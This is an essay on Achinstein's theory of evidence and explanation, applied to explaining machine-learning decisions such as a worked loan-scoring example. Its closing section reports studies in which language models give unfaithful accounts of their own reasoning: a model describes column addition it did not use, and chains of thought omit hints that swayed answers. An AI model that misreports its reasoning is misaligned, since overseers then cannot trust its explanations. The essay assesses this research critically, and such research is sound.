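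Jones is a harder case. He ate a pound of arsenic, but a bus killed him before the poison could. At one o'clock, anyone who had seen him eat it had a very good reason to believe he would be dead by noon the next day. But the arsenic didn't explain his death, and we may suppose that nothing else explained both the meal and the death. So his eating the arsenic was only potential evidence of his death, even though the prediction was correct. Achinstein can compare this to a man who gets the time right by reading a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The man's belief is true and perhaps justified, but we wouldn't say he knew the time.

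The requirement that *e* not entail *h* is harder to defend. Achinstein thinks that an *e* that entails *h* is "too good to be evidence". For example, the fact that someone is a female student isn't evidence that she is a student. Huang replies with an example. If there are 50 people in a room, the probability that at least two share a birthday is about 97 per cent. If there are 366, none born on 29 February, a shared birthday is certain. Huang counts the number of people as evidence in both cases, but Achinstein has to say it is evidence only in the first. It would be very strange if the number of people stopped being evidence once it made a shared birthday certain.

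### A definition without explanation

The 2011 reviewer proposed a definition of evidence that doesn't mention explanation: *e* is evidence for *h* if and only if *h* is probable given *e* and more probable than without *e*. Huang defends a very similar definition.

This gives the right result for the lottery, because John's victory remains improbable. It excludes the pills, which don't raise a probability that is already 100 per cent, and includes the barometer and the spots. It also handles the Monty Hall problem, which Huang uses to compare theories of evidence. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3. So door 2 is now twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car. Its probability has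 risen from 1/3 to 2/3, which makes the host's choice evidence for door 2. Achinstein's definition gives the same result, because the position of the car would explain why the host chose door 3.

Achinstein has a case that might refute the simpler definition. In it, we believe that a patient is taking a medicine that relieves his symptoms with a probability of 0.95, but then learn that he is actually taking another medicine, which relieves them with a probability of 0.90. Achinstein thinks this new information is evidence that the patient will get relief, although it lowers the probability of relief.

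The reviewer gives two answers. One is that we may be comparing 0.90 with the probability before we heard about either medicine, which was presumably much lower. The other is that the new information is a good reason to believe that the patient will get relief, but isn't evidence of it.

The first answer is convincing if we were wrong about the first medicine, because we should then ignore what we had been told about it. It is less convincing if the patient really did take the first medicine and the second then stopped it from working. We would then have no reason to leave the first medicine out of the background information, yet many people would still cite the second as evidence that he will feel better. The second answer avoids this problem, but anyone who gives it must accept that there is a kind of good reason to believe something that doesn't depend on raising its probability, which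 is the kind Achinstein wanted to define.

A different case seems to favour the reviewer. The philosopher Elliott Sober imagined that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both been rising for a long time, for unrelated reasons. If we learn only that the sea was higher than its average for the period in some unspecified year, that year was probably late in the period, so bread was probably expensive too. The sea level therefore looks like evidence about the price of bread, but neither affected the other and they have no common cause. Achinstein could say that the lateness of the year explains both, but that would be a strange sort of explanation. Anyone who doesn't accept it has to conclude that the sea level isn't evidence about the price of bread.

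### Evidence that nobody can recognise

Achinstein describes his theory of evidence as a response to a dean of science who thought philosophical theories of evidence were useless to scientists. Three of his critics, Kitcher, Gerald Doppelt and Kent Staley, think the dean would not be satisfied. According to Newman, Doppelt complains that the definition doesn't let scientists judge whether they have evidence in a particular case. Kitcher compares the definition to advising scientists to believe the truth without telling them how to recognise it. Staley thinks epistemic-situation evidence is the more important concept.

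Achinstein replies that he is saying what "evidence" means, not how to find out whether we have any. That is fine in principle, just as a chemist can define water as H₂O without saying how to test a puddle. Achinstein also asks why anyone should care about epistemic-situation evidence. Sam's doctor wants the spots to indicate measles, and being reasonable in thinking that they do is not enough for her.

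Leplin thinks that Achinstein wins most of these exchanges, but that he invited the misunderstanding by promising scientists something useful. Newman is less convinced. He agrees that scientists would like to have veridical evidence, but they often can't know whether they have it, so it isn't obvious that this is the most important concept for them. Newman seems right, because the doctor has to decide on Monday whether to keep Sam away from other people, and she can use only the information she has then.

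Achinstein's main historical example is an experiment on cathode rays, now known to be streams of electrons. In 1883 Heinrich Hertz passed the rays between electrically charged plates, and they didn't bend. He took this as evidence that they carry no charge. In 1897 Thomson removed more of the air from his tube, and the rays bent. The air left in Hertz's tube had hidden the effect. In Achinstein's view, Hertz was justified in his conclusion, but his result was never veridical evidence for it.

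Many historians and scientists would say instead that Hertz had good evidence that misled him. Ordinary English allows both descriptions. People often talk about misleading evidence, but they also say, "We thought we had evidence, and it turned out that we didn't."

Achinstein says Thomson's results were evidence in all four senses. Huang objects that Hertz also believed he had ruled out everything that could interfere, and that nobody can be sure Thomson succeeded. Huang thinks people can usually recognise veridical evidence about unobserved things only in retrospect. For example, irregularities in the orbit of Uranus suggested another planet, but astronomers could recognise them as veridical evidence only after finding Neptune.

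The history of science makes this worry more serious, because many theories that once seemed well supported turned out to be false. Stathis Psillos treats this as evidence about science in general, which scientists have to weigh against their evidence for a particular theory. Achinstein replies that they don't need to, because no explanatory connection links the failure of past theories to the facts that support a current one. Newman has a good answer. If past theories failed because scientists relied on unreliable methods, and scientists still use those methods, then the methods would explain both why the old theories were false and why the current one is.

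### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's rival theory of evidence does include guidance for scientists on what to do. On her theory, data are evidence for a hypothesis if the hypothesis has passed a severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

Huang compares the two theories using a medical test. Of people who have a certain disease, 95 per cent test positive, and only 1 per cent of people without it do. The disease affects one person in 100,000. In a population of 10 million, 100 people have it, and 95 of them test positive. Of the 9,999,900 who don't have it, 99,999 test positive. So the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is

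95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.00095,

or less than one in a thousand. A positive result counts as evidence of the disease on Mayo's theory, since it fits the hypothesis well and would have been very unlikely if the person were healthy. It isn't evidence on Achinstein's theory, because the person almost certainly doesn't have the disease.

Mayo objects to the calculation because one in 100,000 is the probability that someone picked at random has the disease, while this particular person either has it or doesn't. She considers it a fallacy to transfer the probability from the population to the individual. But many doctors routinely do this, and it would be reckless to tell everyone who tests positive that they are probably ill.

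But Achinstein's theory also has an awkward consequence when a test is repeated. Suppose the errors in repeated tests are independent. After a second positive result, the probability of disease is about 8 per cent, and after a third it is about 90 per cent. On Achinstein's definition, the three results together are evidence of the disease, but the first on its own is not, although it multiplies the probability by almost 95 and gives the doctor a good reason to order the second test. Leplin raises a similar problem about Darwin, who thought that the way species fall into groups was real but inconclusive evidence for branching evolution. Achinstein can't say this, because he thinks evidence always justifies belief.

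Psillos thinks the probability threshold of 1/2 is too low. The French physicist Jean Perrin used experiments on tiny particles suspended in liquid to argue that molecules exist, and a probability of just over 1/2 would hardly establish that. Newman reports Achinstein's reply that 1/2 is only a minimum, and that scientists can argue for a much higher probability in a particular case. This reply answers Psillos's objection but leaves the objection involving Darwin unanswered.

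Leplin suspects that Mayo and Achinstein mean different things by "evidence". Achinstein means something that justifies belief, whereas passing a severe test may justify only a lesser degree of confidence. If so, they could both be right about the medical test. Teira finds Mayo's approach more effective for the tests that scientists in many disciplines carry out.

### Is the definition circular?

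Defining evidence in terms of correct explanation may seem circular if we need evidence to know which explanations are correct. For example, a patient's spots are veridical evidence of measles only if measles explains them, and the doctor needs evidence to find out whether it does.

Huang defends Achinstein against this charge. On Achinstein's account, an answer must be true to be correct, but no one needs to have evidence for it. Doctors need evidence to find out whether measles explains the spots, but we can say what it would mean for measles to explain them without using the concept of evidence.

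This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but the definition still inherits every unsettled question about correctness. Carbon-14 atoms have a half-life of 5,730 years, so the probability that a particular atom will decay within ten half-lives, or 57,300 years, is

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.999.

The fact that an atom is carbon-14 therefore seems to be excellent evidence that it will decay by then. But Achinstein's definition requires an explanatory connection, so whether this fact counts as evidence depends on whether Salmon is right that the probabilities explain the decay or Watkins is right that nothing explains why a particular atom decays. It seems wrong to have to settle their dispute before we can say whether we have evidence. The reviewer's definition avoids the problem, since learning that an atom is carbon-14, and not the much more common and stable carbon-12, makes its decay both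 probable and more probable than before.

Achinstein's definition of evidence also doesn't depend on his account of the act of explaining. Speakers and audiences don't affect whether an explanation is correct, so they don't affect whether there is an explanatory connection. Someone who prefers Woodward's theory could use it to say when one fact correctly explains another and keep the rest of the definition. This would work well for barometers and measles, where the connection is causal.

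### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers think explanation and evidence are more closely related than this. They hold that if a hypothesis would explain the facts better than any rival, that is a reason to believe it. They call this inference to the best explanation. A doctor seems to reason this way when she diagnoses measles because it best explains a patient's spots, fever and cough, as does a scientist who believes in atoms because they explain so much.

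Peter Lipton, who defended inference to the best explanation, distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. If "best" means likeliest, we are only being told to believe the most probable explanation, and explaining well plays no part in making it probable. The idea is more interesting if "best" means loveliest, because we would then be using loveliness as a guide to truth.

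Magnus (2013), in *Evidence and Method*, reports that Achinstein attacks this claim at length in his book on Newton and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Achinstein's first objection is that we have no reason to think lovelier explanations are more likely to be true. His second is that philosophers usually understand loveliness as something we can judge *a priori*, by thinking about the hypothesis and the facts it would explain, but whether something is evidence usually depends on further facts about the world.

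He supports the second objection with an example about a drug, which Huang describes. In a study of 1,000 patients who took the drug, 950 got relief. This looks like strong evidence that the drug will relieve the symptoms of a patient called Hilary. But in a second study, 990 of 1,000 patients who didn't take the drug also got relief, and got it faster. So the first result wasn't evidence that the drug works, and nobody could have discovered this just by thinking about it.

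Darrell Rowbottom replied that the background information can include the assumption that the first study was not flawed. We can then work out *a priori* that the result, together with this assumption, supports the hypothesis, and the second study shows only that the assumption is false. Huang thinks that this explains the example as well as Achinstein's account does. If so, a defender of inference to the best explanation can reply in the same way. Which explanation is loveliest may depend on background information, which scientists get by investigating the world.

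Achinstein's first objection doesn't depend on the second. In 1860 Maxwell derived many properties of gases from the assumption that they consist of tiny spherical molecules. According to Magnus, Achinstein thinks Maxwell showed only how gases *could* work, because he had no empirical support for many of his assumptions. In an 1875 paper, Maxwell gave independent reasons for some of them, and Achinstein regards this argument as a positive reason to think the molecular theory might be true. The molecular explanation was already attractive in 1860, but in Achinstein's view that didn't make it probable.

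A defender could answer that the 1860 paper should at least have raised physicists' confidence in molecules, since it accounted for several facts at once. But van Fraassen pointed out that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, we also need a reason to think the true explanation is among those we are considering, and one of them being lovelier than the others isn't such a reason.

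Achinstein recommends that scientists follow rules based on Newton's, such as accepting only causes that they can confirm empirically, and attributing the same kind of effect to the same kind of cause as far as the facts allow. Within these limits, they may aim for the loveliest explanatory system they can find. But as Magnus notes, Achinstein admits that the rules themselves don't justify any conclusion, because whether a conclusion is justified depends on the facts of the case.

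Hubble's two explanations of the red shift, that galaxies are receding and that light loses energy on its way through space, illustrate the difference. The first was lovelier in one respect, since physicists already knew that motion shifts light, whereas nobody knew of any reaction in space that would redden it. Astronomers later found that exploding stars in distant galaxies take longer to fade than nearby ones. We should expect this if the galaxies are receding, because each day's light has further to travel than the last. If the light only lost energy, the stars would look redder but fade at the normal rate.

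## What explains a model's output

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model, a program fitted to data about past customers. The bank refuses Maya a loan because her score is too low. We might want to explain why the model gave Maya a low score, or why people like Maya often fail to repay, which is what the score is supposed to indicate. The score may be good evidence that Maya won't repay, but it doesn't explain why she won't, any more than a falling barometer explains a storm.

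Maya may also want the bank to justify its decision. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan notes that people who work on machine learning often use "explanation" to mean this kind of justification. But how the model works explains Maya's score whether or not the bank was right to rely on it.

### Maya's score

Suppose the model is a simple formula:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job.

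The bank approves anyone who scores at least 2.0. Maya earns 40 thousand, has missed two payments and has been in her job for three years, so her score is

0.04 × 40 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.6 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.9.

This explains her score about as fully as anyone could want, but it doesn't explain why people who miss payments often default on loans. Missed payments may lead to charges that make a debt harder to repay, or an unsteady income may cause both the missed payments and the default. The formula is consistent with both explanations. If the second is true, deleting the missed payments from Maya's file would raise her score without making her more likely to repay.

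### Dividing up a difference

We can read this formula, but a deep neural network may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. One common response is feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. A popular version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

To calculate them for Maya, we choose a reference applicant and change that person's details into Maya's one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on the order, so we average each feature's effect over every possible order. With three features, there are six orders. The averages add up to the difference between the two scores, and a feature that never affects the score gets zero.

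Let the reference be the average applicant, who earns 50 thousand, has missed 0.4 payments and has been in the job for five years. This applicant scores 2.3. The order doesn't matter here because the formula simply adds up its parts, so each Shapley value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between Maya and the reference:

- Income: 0.04 × (40 − 50) = −0.4
- Missed payments: −0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = −0.8
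- Years in job: 0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2

These add up to −1.4, the difference between 2.3 and Maya's 0.9.

If the reference is instead someone who also earns 40 thousand, but has missed no payments and has been in the job for ten years, the reference score is 2.6. The Shapley values are then 0 for income, −1.0 for missed payments and −0.7 for years in the job. Maya and the formula are the same as before, but income now accounts for none of the difference in scores, whereas it accounted for more than a quarter of the difference from the first reference.

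Choosing a reference amounts to choosing a contrast class, van Fraassen's term for the alternatives against which someone asks a why-question. Maya's income helps to explain why she scored lower than the average applicant. It can't explain why she scored lower than someone with the same income, just as syphilis can't explain why John has paresis when his friend with syphilis doesn't. The two sets of values correctly answer different questions. If the bank tells Maya only that her missed payments contributed −0.8, she may conclude that a clean record would add 0.8 to her score. It would add 1.0, because the −0.8 is measured against the average applicant, who has missed 0.4 payments.

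Shapley values are harder to interpret when features interact. Suppose the bank adds a rule that takes another 0.6 off the score of anyone who has missed a payment and has been in their job for less than five years. Maya's score falls to 0.3, and the ten-year employee still scores 2.6. If we change the missed payments first, they lower the score by 1.0 and the years in the job lower it by 1.3. If we change the years first, they lower it by 0.7 and the missed payments lower it by 1.6. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of −1.3 for missed payments and −1.0 for years in the job. But missing two payments never lowers anyone's score by 1.3, because the drop is 1.0 for someone with ten years in the job and 1.6 for someone with three.

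### Surrogates and counterfactuals

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a particular case. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, builds one by making many small changes to the input, recording how the complicated model's output changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results.

Suppose that Maya can't see the bank's revised formula, and that a program tries out applicants very like her, all with one to three missed payments and two to four years in their jobs. The extra rule takes 0.6 off every one of these scores, so the following surrogate fits them perfectly:

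score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job − 0.6.

According to this surrogate, if Maya had missed no payments and spent one more year in her job, she would have scored 1.4 and the bank would have refused her. But the extra rule doesn't apply to people who have missed no payments, so she would actually have scored 2.0 and got the loan. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) therefore requires such simplified models to be as faithful as possible to the original and "absolutely transparent about their limitations".

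One counterfactual explanation is that Maya would have reached 2.0 with no missed payments and one more year in her job. This is true under both the original formula and the revised one, and she can understand it without seeing either. But there are many others. Under the original formula, she would also have reached 2.0 if she had earned 67.5 thousand, or if she had been in her job for 14 years. Whoever designs the software has to decide which changes to mention. A demonstration system from IBM lists a small set of changes that would together reverse a refusal. One fictional customer learns that the average age of her accounts should rise from 73 to 80 months, that the share of her accounts that have never been in arrears should rise from 87 to 89 per cent, and that two months should have passed since her latest credit inquiry.

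### Judging the four methods

Deriving Maya's score from the formula comes closest to what Hempel wanted. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the formula covers every applicant. It is hardly a law of nature, since the bank could change it tomorrow. It also raises the flagpole problem again. From Maya's score, missed payments and years in her job, we can derive her income:

(0.9 + 1.0 − 0.3) / 0.04 = 40.

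But her score doesn't explain why she earns 40 thousand.

The other methods do worse by Hempel's standard. The Shapley values and the reference score entail Maya's score, but only because the method makes them add up to it. They also include no general statement that could serve as a law. The surrogate is a general statement, but it is false for applicants who aren't like Maya. The counterfactual doesn't entail that the bank refused her. The formula also does better by Kitcher's theory, since it covers every applicant with one pattern of argument, whereas different groups of applicants may need different surrogates.

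Woodward would judge each method by how well it shows what would have happened if things had been different. The formula shows this for every possible change. Changing Maya's income changes her score, but changing the score by hand wouldn't change her income, which solves the flagpole problem. The surrogate, like Hooke's law for springs, holds for small changes and fails for large ones. The counterfactual gives one correct answer about what would have happened. Anyone who knows the reference applicant's details can recover the original formula's weights from the Shapley values, but they can't do this with the revised formula, because each value is an average over different orders.

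For van Fraassen, how good a method is depends on the question. Shapley values suit the question of why Maya scored lower than someone else, if the bank names that person. Counterfactuals seem to suit the question of why the bank refused her rather than approving her. Páez disagrees, because an answer to that question has to state a fact, such as that Maya missed two payments, and a counterfactual describes something that didn't happen. Earning 67.5 thousand is one of the changes that would have got Maya the loan, but few people would say that the bank refused her because she doesn't earn that much.

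Achinstein would distinguish between an explanation being correct and its being good for a particular audience. An auditor checking how the bank treats its customers needs the formula. Maya may find a counterfactual more useful, especially if it follows the instruction "Mention only things the customer can change". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) applies the same distinction to machine learning. It argues that explanations are pointless if users can't understand them, but that we still need a standard of goodness that isn't merely subjective.

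An explanation of a deep neural network's output can be correct but far from good. Someone who had all the network's weights could in principle work out each output by hand, but this might take a lifetime, and the derivation would help nobody even though it was correct.

### Circuits

Of these methods, only the derivation describes what happens inside a model between the input and the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and passes the answer to the next layer. A circuit is a group of units and connections that together do an identifiable job. To explain an output by a circuit, we identify the parts, say what each one does, and show how together they produce the output, just as we explain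 the circulation of the blood by the chambers and valves of the heart.

Suppose the bank runs its revised formula on a small network. Let M be 1 if an applicant has missed any payments and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the applicant has been in their job for less than five years and 0 if not. One unit computes

H = max(0, M + Y − 1),

which is 1 if M and Y are both 1, and otherwise 0. The network then subtracts 0.6 × H from the score. This is the circuit for the extra rule.

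A researcher who doesn't know about the rule may notice that H is 1 for many of the people the bank refuses. But another unit, K, could be 1 for exactly the same people without being connected to the output, like the chalk on Salmon's billiard ball. To find out which unit matters, the researcher can set each to 0 in turn and run Maya's application again. Her score stays at 0.3 when K is set to 0 but rises to 0.9 when H is.

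A more precise test, called activation patching, copies a value from one run of the network into another. With no missed payments, Maya would have scored 1.9 instead of 0.3, a difference of 1.6. The researcher runs the network on this hypothetical application, copies its value of H, which is 0, into the run on Maya's real application, and changes nothing else. Her score rises by 0.6, so 0.6 of the 1.6 difference passes through H, and the other 1.0 reaches the output by another route.

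These tests are interventions in Woodward's sense, and they are much better controlled than most interventions in medicine, because a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from exactly the same starting point.

They can still mislead. Suppose the network has a backup unit,

B = max(0, M + Y − 1 − H),

and also subtracts 0.6 × B from the score. For Maya, H is 1 and B is 0. If the researcher sets H to 0, B becomes 1 and her score stays at 0.3, so H seems to make no difference. This is like the case of Jones, whom a bus killed before the arsenic in his body could. The solution is the same too. If the researcher holds B at its actual value of 0 and then removes H, the score rises to 0.9, which shows that H was responsible for the lower score. The problem isn't only theoretical, as researchers found backup components in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in 2022.

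Successful tests show only what H does on the applications tried. They don't prove that "missed a payment and is new to the job" is the right description of what H detects, because in a real network other descriptions may fit the same results. And a complete account of the circuit would explain only why Maya got her score. It wouldn't show that people who have missed payments and recently changed jobs are especially likely to default.

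### Achinstein's theory as software

An account of a circuit would do little to help Maya, who may not know what a credit inquiry is. Sovrano and Vitali, computer scientists at the University of Bologna, used Achinstein's theory to try to build software that explains things to people like her.

Achinstein requires an explainer to have a certain intention, which the two authors considered too abstract to program. They noticed that people who explain something well tend to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. A lecturer, for example, often begins with an overview because the students don't know enough to ask anything. So they redefined the illocutionary part of explaining as answering these implicit questions as well as the explicit one. If the software has no information about the user, it answers general questions such as why, how, what, what for, who, when and where.

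The program picks out the concepts in a collection of documents. For each concept, it uses a language model to estimate how well each passage answers each of the general questions, and keeps the passages that score above a threshold. When a user clicks a term such as "inquiry", an overview opens with the selected passages and more clickable terms.

In their first study, they added these overviews to a copy of IBM's credit system. They recruited 103 people online and kept the results of 97, of whom 48 used the original system and 49 the extended one. Everyone answered seven questions, such as how an account can become delinquent, and those with the original system could also search the web. The people with the overviews gave more correct answers (U = 931, p = 0.036). If the overviews made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 4 per cent of the time. But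 users of the extended system weren't more satisfied, and they found it more cumbersome.

The second study, *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, involved 68 students, 55 of whom also tested a system that predicts heart disease. Each student used one of three tools. The first showed the model's output and its standard explanation, with links to more than 50 printed pages' worth of background information. The second organised this material into overviews that answered only "how" and "why" questions. The third answered many more kinds of question and let students type their own.

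The main analysis covered only students with middling scores on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. With the credit system, students who used the third tool gave more correct answers than those who used the first (U = 28, p = 0.009). With the heart system, the difference was less clear (U = 19, p = 0.032). But each measure involved three comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. After a standard correction for this, only the credit result remains significant among the main comparisons.

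Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that the sample was small and that they can't fully separate the effect of the explanations from that of the interface. The third tool also differed from the second in two ways at once, since it answered more implicit questions and let students ask their own. Many of the quiz questions, such as what kind of chest pain people feel with angina, have little to do with why the model gave a particular output. The studies give some evidence that the software helps people find information, but much less evidence that it explains a model to them.

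The authors say their version has the advantage of needing no model of human intention. But on their definition, an encyclopedia that answered enough questions would be explaining things to its readers, whatever its writers intended. The definition also implies that a mechanic who says only that a radiator cracked because the water in it froze might not be explaining anything, because he hasn't answered any further questions.

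The program also omits Achinstein's belief condition, because it estimates only how well a passage fits a question, and a false passage may fit perfectly. Sovrano and Vitali (2021) later built a measure of explainability on the same idea in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, and it has the same limitation. It scores how well a text answers the general questions, and they say explicitly that truthfulness is a separate matter.

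One could reply that the bank has the intention and uses the software to carry it out, as it might use a printed leaflet. That works better for the leaflet, because someone at the bank has read and believes it. Perhaps nobody there has seen the passages that the software selects for Maya. Those passages may still *be* an explanation on Achinstein's account, since a person could use them to explain why the bank refused her, but it doesn't follow that the software has explained anything.

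### Understanding the model or the world

Páez also wants an approach that considers users, but he sets Achinstein's and van Fraassen's theories aside because he thinks they make explanation wholly subjective. This is unfair to Achinstein, who holds that the audience affects whether an explanation is good but not whether it is correct.

Páez proposes starting from understanding instead. He argues that scientific explanations have to be true, but that nobody can give a true explanation of a particular decision by an opaque model. People can still gain understanding from things that aren't strictly true. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of the tunnels, but it helps passengers as long as it gets the lines, stations and connections right. A simplified model of a neural network can help the network's users in the same way. How accurate it has to be depends on who they are and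 what they need it for, and a doctor or a parole officer shouldn't have to be a computer scientist to understand it.

Páez's premise about truth is doubtful. One of his reasons is that training a network involves randomness. But that randomness affects which weights the network ends up with, and once they are fixed, an ordinary network calculates its output without further randomness. So a true explanation of the output exists, although it may be far too long for anyone to follow. We also don't have to give up truth to use a simplified model. The bank's formula doesn't take 0.6 off everyone's score, but scores do behave this way for applicants very like Maya. Páez himself wants users to know such limits, and an explanation that states them can be both simple and correct.

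He is more convincing when he argues that people can't understand a decision without some understanding of the whole model. He says that trying a few inputs gives them only weak grounds for generalising. The surrogate for the revised formula illustrates this, because someone who tested only applicants very like Maya would never discover that the extra penalty disappears for people with no missed payments.

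Sullivan asks whether we have to understand a model to understand the world through it. She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing we want to understand, is often a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity.

Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows how fairly mild preferences *could* produce segregated neighbourhoods. Researchers had to study real neighbourhoods to find out whether they do, and years later found only limited evidence. Knowing how each coin moved, or which programming language a computer version used, wouldn't have helped them find out.

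Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on 76,214 patients, and it was more accurate than rival models, even for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. One of its creators said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks the model still explains how it is *possible* to predict schizophrenia from medical records. It doesn't explain why a particular patient develops schizophrenia, and she thinks this is mainly because we lack evidence that the patterns it uses reflect what makes a difference to the disease.

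Maya's case supports this view. The bank's original formula is completely transparent, but it doesn't explain why people default. For that, we would need evidence about borrowers, for example on whether unsteady incomes cause both missed payments and defaults.

But opacity can make it harder to get the right evidence. Sullivan mentions an image classifier that distinguished dogs from wolves by the snow in the background. Researchers have to know which parts of the picture the model relies on to discover such a mistake. She accepts this, but thinks that methods that highlight the most influential parts of an image often reveal enough. They may reveal enough in the snow example, but if a model of disease uses a complicated combination of hundreds of medical records, a rough indication of which records matter may not tell researchers what to look for in patients. Her claim is therefore more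 plausible if understanding means learning what is possible or where to investigate than if it means knowing why something happens.

Sullivan later compared machine-learning models to highly idealised "toy" models like Schelling's. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead treats them as phenomenological models, roughly ones that capture patterns in the data without describing what produces them. That seems to fit the bank's formula better. Schelling's model describes a mechanism that might be at work in real cities, but the formula doesn't describe how missed payments lead to default.

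Páez and Sullivan disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly trying to explain different things. Sullivan agrees that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works, which Maya needs to know to understand her score. An economist who wants to know why people default needs evidence about borrowers more than details of the bank's software. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan adds that we need more evidence and transparency when a mistake could do more harm. By that standard, a hospital using a model to choose treatments should know more about the model and the disease than a shop using one to recommend films needs to know about its software and its customers.

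## When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, a neural network that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Maya can ask it why it turned her down, and it will reply in fluent English. The model that made the decision now also writes the explanation, whereas Shapley values, surrogates and circuits come from someone examining a model from outside.

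Many recent language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A model can also give reasons afterwards if a user asks. Either explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", units that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. Then they mapped which features led to the answer.

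They found two calculations running side by side. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits to get the last digit of the sum, which must be 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn to add this way at school, but the tracing showed the same two calculations as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do sums in a different way.

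Whether the model's reply is a correct explanation depends on the question. It correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, and may be a good explanation for a seven-year-old, but it is an incorrect explanation of how the model got 95.

The researchers say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so they may have missed something in this one. But they also tested the feature for adding 6 and 9 directly. The model uses this feature to complete journal citations. In one citation, the model in effect adds the volume number to the year before the journal began and predicts 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what they say it does, but it doesn't rule out other contributions to the sum.

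### Planted hints

Researchers can't trace a circuit for every answer, so they also test a model's stated reasoning by adding something to the prompt that they can show affects the answer. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that features of a prompt, such as a claim that an expert favours a particular answer, can influence a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought.

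Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports the rates as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint might be that a Stanford professor favours C, another that the model chose C in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it pointed to. With the five kinds of hint that added text to the question, this happened 10,276 times. Another model, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging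 the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young thinks the score was higher because the new hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient, and perhaps because the model had changed between the studies. We can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless we know how the researchers worded the hints and what they counted as acknowledging one.

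Suppose a model chooses B without a hint and C when the prompt includes a hint that the professor favours C. It might write, "The professor says C. Let me check. The enzyme needs zinc, so it's C." This mentions the hint but doesn't give it as the reason. Young's other classifier, which counted any tell-tale phrase as acknowledgement, found it in 97.3 per cent of cases with professor hints. The judge, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, found acknowledgement in only 53.9 per cent.

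The judge's question is closer to what we want to know. The enzyme may well need zinc, but that was just as true when the model chose B. Unlike the professor's opinion, it therefore can't explain why the model chose C *rather than B*.

Many users see only the final answer, which is less informative than the chain of thought. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed one of 12 models. In 55.4 per cent of them, only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8 per cent neither the chain of thought nor the answer did. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no acknowledgement in about two-thirds of the cases. The prompts told the models to select one option, and a short reply to such a prompt leaves out most reasons, including the hint. Young's claim that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement therefore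 goes beyond the evidence.

### People who don't know their own reasons

People also give reasons that had little influence on what they did. In a well-known study published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers which pair was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

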